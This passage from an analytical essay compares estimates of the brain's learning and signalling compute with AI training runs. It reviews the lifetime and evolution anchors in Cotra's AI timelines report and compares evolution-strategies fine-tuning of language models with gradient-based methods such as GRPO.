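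Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs low-power electronics, used minimum figures of 41 FLOP per spike for signalling and 10 for learning. The table shows these budgets as shares, with an artificial network for comparison.

| Budget | Signalling, FLOP per spike | Learning, FLOP per spike | Learning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpeshkar | 41 | 10 | 20% |
| Pearlmutter, best guess | 100 | 100 | 50% |
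| Artificial network with backpropagation | 2 per parameter per token | 4 per parameter per token | 67% |
| Pearlmutter, factor of six | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| Richards | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Pearlmutter's budget for learning is ten times Richards's in FLOP but a smaller share of the total. A high share in this table can simply reflect an assumption that signalling takes very little compute.

Marblestone's best guess was 10 to 100 FLOP per spike overall. Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist interviewed, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. This would raise the budget, since there are considerably more ion channels than synapses. The budget would also be much larger if synapses needed updates continuously, not only when a spike arrives. One FLOP per synapse per millisecond comes to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one FLOP per spike.

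### What corresponds to a backward pass

In an artificial network, the backward pass carries the error back to every unit. If a unit's error is δ, gradient descent changes the weight that connects it to an input x by

Δw = −ηδx,

where η is the learning rate. Every unit has its own δ, which depends on all the layers between that unit and the output.

The simplest proposals for the brain have no counterpart to carrying the error. In a Hebbian rule, the change depends on the activity x of the sending neuron and the activity y of the receiving one, both of which are available at the synapse. A three-factor rule adds a general signal m, such as the release of dopamine after a reward:

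Δw = ηmxy.

Marblestone gave the example of a synapse that gets stronger if both its neurons were active and dopamine arrived within about the last three seconds. This update takes only a few FLOP, but many synapses share the same dopamine signal, m, so it doesn't indicate which of them contributed to a good outcome. Such rules therefore tend to need more experience than backpropagation to train a deep network, so fewer FLOP per update don't necessarily reduce the total.

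Other proposals give each neuron something closer to its own δ. One obstacle is that the backward pass multiplies the error by the same weights as the forward pass. Chemical synapses carry signals mostly in one direction, so the error would need separate return connections with their own weights. The cortex has many feedback connections, and in simulations small networks can learn even when the return weights are random and fixed, because the forward weights adapt to them.

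The same neuron would then have to handle both the ordinary signal and the error, and keep them separate. According to Marblestone, in current theories the two arrive at different parts of the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its input. The error arriving in one part has to change synapses in another, which Marblestone didn't think would take much computation. Marblestone thought both this method and three-factor rules would take within one or two orders of magnitude of one FLOP per spike.

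Some of the brain's activity during sleep may also contribute to learning. When rats sleep, neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, repeat patterns of activity from earlier experiences. Many neuroscientists think this replay helps the rest of the cortex learn gradually from recent events. Replay is more like the stored rollouts that Yoo and colleagues reused in reinforcement learning than like a backward pass, because it presents old experience again and some other mechanism still has to change the weights. If replay counts as learning, so do many of the spikes during sleep, which the budgets above would count as signalling.

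None of these proposals divides the brain's work into separate passes. A computer changes the weights only after both passes are complete, but in a brain, new input keeps arriving while synapses are still changing in response to the old. These changes last anywhere from a fraction of a second to years, and some memories may consist of ongoing patterns of spikes, with no change in weights. Marblestone also suggested that the brain may have so many neurons mainly because they make learning easier, and that a much smaller network could do what an adult brain has learned to do. If so, much of the signalling would also serve learning.

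A "backward share" for the brain is therefore a property of the chosen model, and researchers can't check the shares in the table by measuring a brain, though they can measure its energy use.

### The energy cost of forming memories

Fruit flies use a noticeable amount of energy to form long-term memories. Van Rossum (2023), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, cites a conditioning experiment in which forming such a memory shortened the flies' lives by 20% when the experimenters then starved them. Flies that are already starving stop forming long-term memories, and they died sooner when researchers forced them to form them. Van Rossum and colleagues have estimated the energy used at about 10 millijoules per bit. Nobody knows which process uses most of it, but memories that require new proteins take much more energy than those that don't.

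In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which is equivalent to storing 100 bits per second for 25 years. If each bit took 10 millijoules to store, as in flies, this would use 1 watt, or 5% of the brain's roughly 20 watts. Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after considering people who have memorised thousands of books. Storing that much would take 10 watts, half the brain's power, which is hard to believe. Either people store less than this, or they use less energy per bit than flies do.

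Measurements of the cortex's energy use also limit how much can go to learning. In a breakdown that Carlsmith cites, 28% of the energy goes to keeping neurons at their resting voltage, 13% to spikes and 13% to restoring the balance of ions afterwards. Another 10% maintains the voltage of glia, which are non-neuronal cells. The remaining 36% covers learning and everything else. Carlsmith reads this, "very naively", as evidence that learning less than doubles the total computation. The argument's weakness is that a computer may need many FLOP to simulate a process that uses hardly any energy.

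Van Rossum used artificial networks to study how a brain might save energy on learning. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary backpropagation changed every weight after every image until the network got 95% of test images right, which takes at least 10⁸ changes. Since the true cost of changing a synapse is unknown, van Rossum used the general formula

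M = Σ|δw|^α,

which adds up all the changes δw made during training. With α = 0 it counts the number of changes, and with α = 1 it measures their total size.

Larger networks learned in fewer steps but used more energy. Van Rossum's fitted curves imply that going from 100 to 10,000 hidden units cuts the number of steps by about two thirds, while the number of synaptic changes rises 32-fold and their total size 7-fold. Most of those changes were unnecessary. Van Rossum calculated that a network with 1,000 hidden units can still learn the task when only a tenth of its input connections can change. Picking a fixed set of these connections at random saved a lot of energy, but picking a new set for every image saved none, because learning became slower. Van Rossum saved more by changing only the synapses with the largest updates and by restricting learning to connected paths through the network.

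These savings are in the number and size of weight changes, and the saving in FLOP can be much smaller. A computer has to calculate all the updates to find the largest ones. Fixing in advance which weights can change avoids some weight gradients, as with frozen layers in fine-tuning, but the computer still has to propagate the error back through the network. The brain may well limit lasting changes, which seem to take a lot of energy, and do much more computation to decide where to make them. Low energy use for plasticity therefore doesn't rule out Richards's tenfold budget.

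### Comparing a childhood with a training run

If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds), including time asleep. Forecasters call this kind of estimate the lifetime anchor.

Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 38 times as much. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives about 5 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, a figure it takes from an AI model's summary of an Epoch AI estimate. According to the same summary, GPT-4.5, an earlier and larger model, took more than 10²⁶. If the largest runs grew for another year at the four- to fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI found, they would reach around 5 × 10²⁶.

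The table also shows the FLOP in forward passes alone, which is a third of the total for Llama. The figures for the other two are based on the assumption that 40% of the compute went to reinforcement learning, half of it in forward passes.

| Training run | Total FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁴ | FLOP in forward passes | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 13 |
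| GPT-5 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Large run in 2026 (extrapolated) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 200 |

Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain is meant to cover learning as well as signalling, so it is more comparable to a run's total training compute than to its forward passes alone. Forward passes would be the right comparison if the estimate covered only signalling. The choice changes the result by a factor of 2.5 to 3, but all of these runs exceed the anchor either way.

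The comparison depends far more on the brain estimate than on whether the backward pass is counted. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP for the lifetime. Llama's training took 3,800 times the lower figure and about 40% of the higher one. If only forward passes are counted, it took 1,300 times the lower figure and 13% of the higher one. Leaving out the backward pass therefore doesn't change which side is larger at either end of the range.

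A rough calculation of the errors leads to the same conclusion. The number of synapses and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of about three either way, and the FLOP per spike by a factor of ten. If these errors are independent, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 17 either way. Adding another uncertainty of a factor of three raises this only to 21, while adding a factor of ten instead raises it to 38.

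The assumed learning budget can therefore change the anchor substantially. With 10¹⁴ spikes per second and one FLOP for each, signalling over a lifetime takes 10²³ FLOP, and Llama's total is 380 times that. Adding a backward pass at the ratio for artificial networks raises the lifetime total to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Llama's is 127 times as large. Adding Richards's budget instead raises it to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama's is 35 times as large. If every synapse needed one FLOP per millisecond for learning, a lifetime would take at least 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Llama's total.

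### Cotra's use of the anchor

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made the lifetime anchor well known. Cotra wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, then projected when a developer could afford them. *Draft report on AI timelines*, which announced the work in 2020, described the numbers as "very much in flux".

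Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor centred on 1,000, because human technology is often less efficient than its natural counterpart. This gives 10²⁷ FLOP. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the final median was about 10²⁸, partly because the anchor would otherwise have implied a substantial chance that a system like AlphaStar could already have been transformative. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

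| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

The neural network anchors, which have most of the weight, also start from Carlsmith's estimate. They assume a model that needs about as many FLOP as the brain to process one second of experience, and multiply that number of FLOP by the amount of experience a network of that size would need for training. The horizon, which is the time it takes to find out whether a change to the model was an improvement, ranges from about a second to 30 years.

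If the brain figure measures the computation needed to run the model, training on the same experience takes three times as much because of the backward pass, so a formula built on Cotra's approach should multiply by three. This would raise the short-horizon median from 10³² to 3 × 10³² FLOP, a small change compared with the range of possible horizons, which spans a factor of a billion. If the brain figure already includes computation for learning, as Carlsmith's does, multiplying by three counts some of the learning twice.

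### Is one lifetime the right comparison?

Byrnes thinks Cotra gave the lifetime anchor too little weight. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he mostly rejects the common view that evolution has already done much of the brain's training and a child only finishes it. Evolution did supply an architecture and good settings for learning, but Byrnes expects that a small team of programmers could find adequate ones by trial and error. Most of an adult's capability would then come from learning within one lifetime, and software that learned in the same way could become as capable with a similar amount of computation.

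Byrnes has also objected to the factor of 1,000 for human inefficiency. Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so it includes the inefficiency of imitating neurons with arithmetic, and adding another factor counts that inefficiency twice. The objection is convincing for software that works like a brain, but much less so for the networks developers train, which need far more data than a child does.

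Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit for running a human-level system. This assumes at most 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and one FLOP for each, with no separate budget for learning. Including Richards's budget for learning would raise the limit to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Byrnes expects that writing the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons would reduce the computation by a factor of about 100. That would more than offset the missing learning budget, but Byrnes admits to giving no justification for the number.

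At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a brain performs 6 × 10²² FLOP in its first 20 years, about a six-hundredth of the computation used to train Llama. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites a claim that the ratio could be several hundred million for AI.

A similar ratio for Llama shows how little of this gap comes from the backward pass. People read about 3 to 4 words per second, or perhaps 4.5 tokens, which is 140 million tokens in a year without breaks. Llama trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would take 110,000 years to read at that speed. Because of the backward pass, each token took three times as many FLOP in training as it does when the model is running, so training took as much computation as running the model at human reading speed for 330,000 years. Nearly all of the difference from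 the engineer's 20 comes from the amount of data. A brain also keeps learning while it works, so its yearly computation already includes whatever its counterpart of the backward pass requires.

One explanation for the gap is that people die too soon to make full use of their brains. Developers often train language models on about 20 tokens per parameter. If synapses count as parameters, a brain with 10¹⁴ of them would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or about 14 million years of reading. Byrnes thinks this explanation is partly right but doubts that it accounts for most of the gap, partly because people's skills often stop improving long before they die. If the brain does use a different kind of learning algorithm, there is also little reason to expect the 20-token ratio to apply to it.

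Other critics reject the use of biology altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that the brain's computation is little guide to how much a very different technology will need. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* sides with Yudkowsky and explains the objection using Fermi estimates, which multiply several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But the method fails if one of the quantities has no real connection to the answer, and averaging several such estimates doesn't fix the problem.

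This criticism applies more strongly to some of Cotra's anchors than to others. The brain shows that a certain amount of computation can support human abilities, so Carlsmith's figure can be read as an estimate of a sufficient amount. Inferring training compute from that figure is less secure, because nobody knows how to write software that learns as efficiently as a brain. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. For the lifetime anchor, even that use assumes that developers won't find a learning method that needs less computation than a child uses.

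### What the retrospectives found

Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) that this was about 20 years too late. He blames the growth rates more than the anchors, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year instead of the expected 1.3. Cotra had based her estimate of this progress mainly on one study of image classifiers and had said it was the part of the model she had researched least. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

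At these growth rates, the dispute about the backward pass has a limited effect on forecasts. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a missing factor of three shifts a forecast by about ten months. At 10.7-fold growth, it shifts the forecast by less than six months, and even Richards's tenfold learning budget shifts it by only about a year.

The retrospective is weaker evidence for the anchors themselves. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the forecast. So a good forecast with corrected growth rates doesn't show that the lifetime anchor, or any other extreme anchor, was sensible. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes an imaginary economist whose forecast allows for both the Second Coming and an alien landing, and a chancellor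 who defends the economist on the grounds that the two cancel out.

The lifetime anchor can be roughly tested on its own. It is stated in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, so later runs need an adjustment for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, which is more than Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁸. No model of 2025 had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so Cotra's low weight for this anchor looks reasonable for the kind of training that developers use. Byrnes's version has not been tested this way because it concerns an algorithm that nobody has written.

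Alexander and the critics also disagree about whether AI changed in a way the report couldn't have captured. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* emphasises that GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each took roughly 100 times as much as the one before. Part of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Alexander thinks this change was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. A comparison with brains, though, depends on which FLOP one counts, because reasoning when a model is used takes only forward passes and isn't included in training totals, while the estimate for a human lifetime includes all of the person's thinking.

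## Evolution and training without gradients

The largest of Cotra's anchors treats the whole of animal evolution as the training run that produced the human brain. It multiplies three numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first number is the time since neurons appeared, about a billion years. (A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of three makes little difference here.) The other two describe an average moment during that time. Most animals with neurons are tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, a small worm, as the typical ancestor. Even today's population of about 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, does slightly less computation than the worms' 10²⁵ FLOP/s. For nearly all of the billion years, there were no people. At the worms' rate, training Llama 3.1 405B took as much computation as four seconds of evolution.

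Evolution has no backward pass. An animal's nervous system runs during its life, and if the animal reproduces, it passes on its genes with some random changes. No step computes which genetic changes would have helped. Animals do learn, and some of the 10⁴ FLOP/s may go to that, but their offspring don't inherit what they learned. The backward share of the 10⁴¹ FLOP is therefore zero.

### Objections to the evolution anchor

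Cotra meant the anchor as a soft upper bound, assuming that human engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection. The most important objections are therefore those that imply it is too low. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms and estimated how much each would change the figure.

Nuño Sempere objected in a blog post that the anchor counts only nervous systems, while rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world the animals lived in. Sempere suggested the game Minecraft and a model of the atmosphere as guides to how much compute that would take. The hardware for these can do 5 × 10¹¹ and 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s respectively, so running it for 10¹⁶ seconds would take at most 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹.

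But that covers one world shared by 10²¹ animals. If every animal needed its own copy of Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Doubling the anchor would allow 10,000 FLOP/s to simulate each animal's surroundings, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Nobody knows whether that is enough. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and made little progress. At the other extreme, a blogger called meanderingmoose proposed simulating every atom. Assuming ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, a factor of a million for everything else, and one FLOP per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

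Another criticism is that people can only observe a lineage that succeeded. If intelligence required several very unlikely steps, most reruns of evolution would fail, and 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough for only one attempt. The researcher Ege Erdil estimated that this could raise the anchor by up to a factor of a million. Erdil also gave a reason to make no adjustment. In the model behind the estimate, unlikely steps are evenly spaced on average, so the last one would have happened around 300 million years ago. The abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have developed within the last 10 million years, which suggests that they were not among the unlikely steps.

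Hobbhahn, who measured the compute used by backward passes, argued that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that Cotra's evolution anchor deserves a weight of 3% instead of 10%. Evolution also had no aim of producing intelligence, whereas AI developers do.

### Limits based on energy

Erdil proposed a separate estimate based on the energy the Earth receives from the sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so a year of sunlight could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures.

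Erdil then reduced this by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin, a FLOP takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, real systems use far more than the minimum energy, and most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution. That left about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with a person's energy use per FLOP. They calculated this first from the brain's power and then from the energy a whole body gets from food, dividing each by the brain's FLOP/s. The results were 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body's, which are upper bounds if the average joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule used by a person. The best guesses were much lower, about 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

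The closeness of these bounds to 10⁴¹ is only weak support for Cotra's figure. At the efficiency of a brain that uses 20 watts and does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a billion years of the Earth's energy would be enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times the published bound. Ahuja and Schmidt must have used other inputs or made large further reductions, but they don't explain which in the text of their report. They also warn that converting joules to FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed". Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so a limit on what animals computed wouldn't limit the compute needed to rerun evolution on a computer.

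### How evolution strategies work

Researchers can also train neural networks without a backward pass, which gives a more direct way to find out what gradients are worth. One family of methods, evolution strategies (ES), goes back to the 1970s. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models by repeating these steps:

1. Draw n lists of random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ, each with one number for every parameter.
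2. Multiply each list by a small constant σ and add it to the parameters θ, which gives n slightly different models.
3. Run each model on the same problems and score its answers.
4. Subtract the average score from each model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives z₁ to zₙ.
5. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + (α/n) Σ zᵢεᵢ, where α sets the size of the step.

Evolution strategies (ES) move a model's parameters towards random changes that led to above-average scores and away from those that led to below-average scores. ES combines all n changes into a single new model, whereas natural selection keeps some individuals and loses the rest.

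Qiu and colleagues used a population of n = 30 models. If each model has N parameters and processes T tokens, the forward passes take 2NTn FLOP per step. Adding the noise, removing it and making the update take about 6N more FLOP per model, excluding random number generation. This is the same as running the model on three extra tokens. The computer doesn't need to store activations for a backward pass, and it can regenerate each list of random numbers from a short seed.

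MeZO, a fine-tuning method that Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, used just one random direction per step. It ran the model at θ + σε and at θ − σε and estimated the gradient of the loss L as

ε × [L(θ + σε) − L(θ − σε)] / 2σ.

The fraction is the slope of the loss in the direction ε. Two forward passes take 4N FLOP per token, compared with 6N for an ordinary training step. MeZO's main attraction was that it saved memory.

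### Why the estimate is noisy

A slope gives only one number, far too little to determine the gradient's N entries. If g is the true gradient and σ is very small, the slope in direction ε is g·ε, the sum of the products of their entries, and the gradient estimate is (g·ε)ε. Its average over all random directions is exactly g, but a single estimate is almost entirely noise. The slope is typically about as large as |g|, the length of the whole gradient, and multiplying it by ε puts a random number of about that size into the estimate for every parameter, including parameters that don't affect the loss.

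The average squared length of the estimate is (N + 2)|g|². Subtracting the |g|² of the true gradient leaves a variance of (N + 1)|g|², and averaging over n directions divides it by n:

noise / signal = (N + 1) / n.

Evolution strategies (ES) need about as many forward passes as the model has parameters to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, which is no better than changing one parameter at a time. A backward pass gives the exact gradient and takes about as much compute as two forward passes, a result known as the cheap gradient principle.

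Training with large populations is also slow on ordinary hardware, because the chip has to read a different set of weights for every model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which avoids this by making each change to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, as LoRA does. The chip can then do the main multiplication for all the models together and add a small correction for each. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters and large populations.

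The low-rank shortcut adds hardly any noise. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), using changes of rank r adds 2(rows + columns + 1)/r to a matrix's variance factor, which is otherwise rows × columns + 1. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 1, the increase is 0.1%.

### Evolution strategies in fine-tuning

A population of 30 works for fine-tuning models with billions of parameters, although by this calculation it should be far too small. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Average accuracy rose from 7.7% to 44.1% with ES, compared with 29.0% with GRPO and 25.6% with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. All methods had the same number of sample evaluations. ES takes 2N FLOP per token and GRPO with a reference model takes 10N, so ES probably used about a fifth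 of GRPO's FLOP.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a much smaller difference in accuracy. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on Countdown, maths, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 steps with a population of 30, ES was about as accurate as GRPO, but it had generated 600,000 answers per task, compared with 40,000 for GRPO, and used 3.7 times as many FLOP. Their count of 8N per token for GRPO includes a reference model that the training didn't need and omits the compute used to generate the answers, but the two errors cancel out.

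ES uses fewer FLOP than GRPO if it needs less than four or five times as many tokens, and experiments have found ratios both above and below that threshold. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), ES generated 4.7 times as many answers for a 3-billion-parameter model, but GRPO's answers were longer and it used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many FLOP as ES. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports that ES needed about half of GRPO's FLOP on two tasks that take many steps. Like the evolution anchor, this count leaves out the compute used to run the environment.

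*How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes another method without gradients, which fits a statistical model to past scores to decide which change to try next. The method used about 30% of GRPO's FLOP and ended with higher accuracy on two maths tests. However, GRPO was a weak baseline on those tests, improving on the original models by only about one percentage point.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO at equal FLOP in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. ES had 32 models answer each problem at 2N FLOP per token, and GRPO had one model answer it 8 times at 8N. GRPO improved accuracy more when the trained model had one attempt at each problem, but ES did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. In one set of tests, GRPO left the model worse than before training on both of these measures in 15 of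 18 comparisons.

Sarkar and colleagues compared ES and GRPO on the same GPU for the same time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model. Because ES needs less memory, it could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. If each update used one such batch and the answers were equally long, ES did about 2.7 times as many FLOP in that time by keeping the GPU busier.

| Experiment | Population | FLOP relative to GRPO | ES result | GRPO result |
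|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, seven models, Countdown | 30 | about 0.2 | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Ba and colleagues, four models, maths | 32 | 1 | better with 16 or 32 attempts | better with one attempt |
| Sarkar and colleagues, RWKV-7, Countdown | up to 1,024 | about 2.7 | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues, average of four tasks, 100 steps | 30 | 3.7 | 75.7% | 76.2% |
| Hoy and colleagues, average of four tasks, 300 steps | 30 | 11 | 79.3% | 76.2% |

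Hoy and colleagues also explain why such small populations can work. Changing a pre-trained model's parameters slightly makes no difference to its score in most directions. Noise in those directions moves the parameters without affecting the task, so they drift at random while the few directions that matter improve. For a pure random walk of S steps, the expected squared distance from the starting point is

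α²SN/n.

With the experiment's settings, the theory predicts that evolution strategies (ES) will move the parameters a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps, and the measured distance was 87.3. GRPO reached similar accuracy but moved the parameters by only 1.0. According to the theory, at most about 8 billionths of the squared movement in each ES step is along the gradient.

The drift does lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After training on the four tasks in turn, the score had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES, whereas with GRPO it had risen slightly to 78.3%.

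### Learning from scratch

ES can only learn if some of the altered models score better than others. A pre-trained model already solves some problems, so a small change can make it solve a few more or a few fewer. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also claims that models specialised in various tasks are common close to the pre-trained parameters. Around a randomly initialised network, however, practically every model fails every problem and gets the same score.

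Even a capable model can have this problem if the population is very small. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) studied populations of two with right-or-wrong scoring. When both models get the same number of answers right, the step has no signal, as in a GRPO group with identical scores. Cho and Han calculated how often this happens and found that a fairly small population avoids it if the model is already good at the task. Ba and colleagues found that larger pre-trained models need smaller populations, the opposite of what one would expect if every parameter mattered equally.

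ES also loses less information in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a single number per answer whether training uses ES or backpropagation. In pre-training, the backward pass uses a separate error for every token, while ES adds those errors into one score.

Sarkar and colleagues pre-trained a small language model from scratch with EGGROLL. It had six layers of width 256, used only 8-bit integers and learned to predict text one character at a time. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, with 16 sequences of text per step. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation. A population of 2, which resembles MeZO, did much worse.

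The largest ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, and the ratio in operations was probably far higher. Each of the million models processed at least one sequence per step, whereas forward and backward passes on 16 sequences take about as much computation as 48 forward passes. If the sequences were equally long, ES needed over 20,000 times as many operations per step. Backpropagation on such a small batch leaves most of a GPU idle, which would explain why the difference in GPU-hours was much smaller.

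The better loss isn't strong evidence for ES, either. The two models had different designs, and the Transformer used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Both also performed poorly. By comparison, Fan and Jaggi's 720-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.7 bits per token on web text, or roughly 0.9 bits per byte, since a token is usually about four bytes.

The population size fits the noise formula, though. A Transformer with these dimensions has about 4.7 million parameters, so the largest population was within a factor of five of that number. By the same reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B would need a population of 405 billion. Each token of training text would take 405 billion forward passes instead of the equivalent of three, and the whole run would take about 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP. This assumes all directions matter equally, which is probably too pessimistic, but even a thousandth of that compute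 would be infeasible.

### Is pre-training more like evolution or a lifetime?

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that people compare AI training with the wrong part of human history. Buckman compares pre-training to evolution, and human learning to what a model picks up from its context, the text it is working on. Evolution and pre-training are both slow, need an enormous amount of experience, and can lose old abilities while gaining new ones. Evolution provides a starting point for every person, and pre-training provides one for every conversation. People can learn a new skill from an explanation or a few examples, and a model can learn one from examples in its context.

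Buckman also notes that, under certain assumptions, natural selection changes a population's traits, on average, in the direction of the gradient of fitness. Backpropagation calculates that direction far more efficiently. ES updates also follow a gradient on average, though individual updates are mostly noise.

The analogy is less convincing for what models and genes store. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, while the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Buckman acknowledges that models have more parameters than people have DNA, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. One reader replied that much of a model's size may serve only to make training easier. That may be true, but pre-training also gives models information about languages, history and programming, which people learn during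 their lives and don't inherit.

A model's context is also a poor counterpart to a lifetime. Llama's context holds about 131,000 tokens, which a person could read in eight hours, and learning from it doesn't change the parameters. Pre-training makes lasting changes after every batch, with a separate correction for each parameter. This makes it more like learning in a brain, where individual synapses change, than like selection, which gives one result per animal.

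Pre-training probably resembles both evolution and human learning, because it starts from random parameters and has to provide what people inherit as well as much of what they learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly thought the right anchor for training was somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review, *Biological Anchors*.

The choice of analogy determines which FLOP to compare. If pre-training is like evolution, the whole training run, including its backward passes, corresponds to the 10⁴¹ FLOP of the evolution anchor, because both totals include all the compute used in the search. Llama's training used about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of that amount. Under the same analogy, the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to running the finished model, which takes only forward passes. Reading at human speed for 32 years would take Llama 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP,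 less than a hundredth of the lifetime anchor.

If pre-training is instead like learning within a life, its total compute should be compared with the lifetime anchor, and Llama's total is 38 times that anchor. The same run can therefore look extremely efficient or rather wasteful depending on the analogy, and the choice of analogy changes the comparison by far more than the factor of three from the backward pass.

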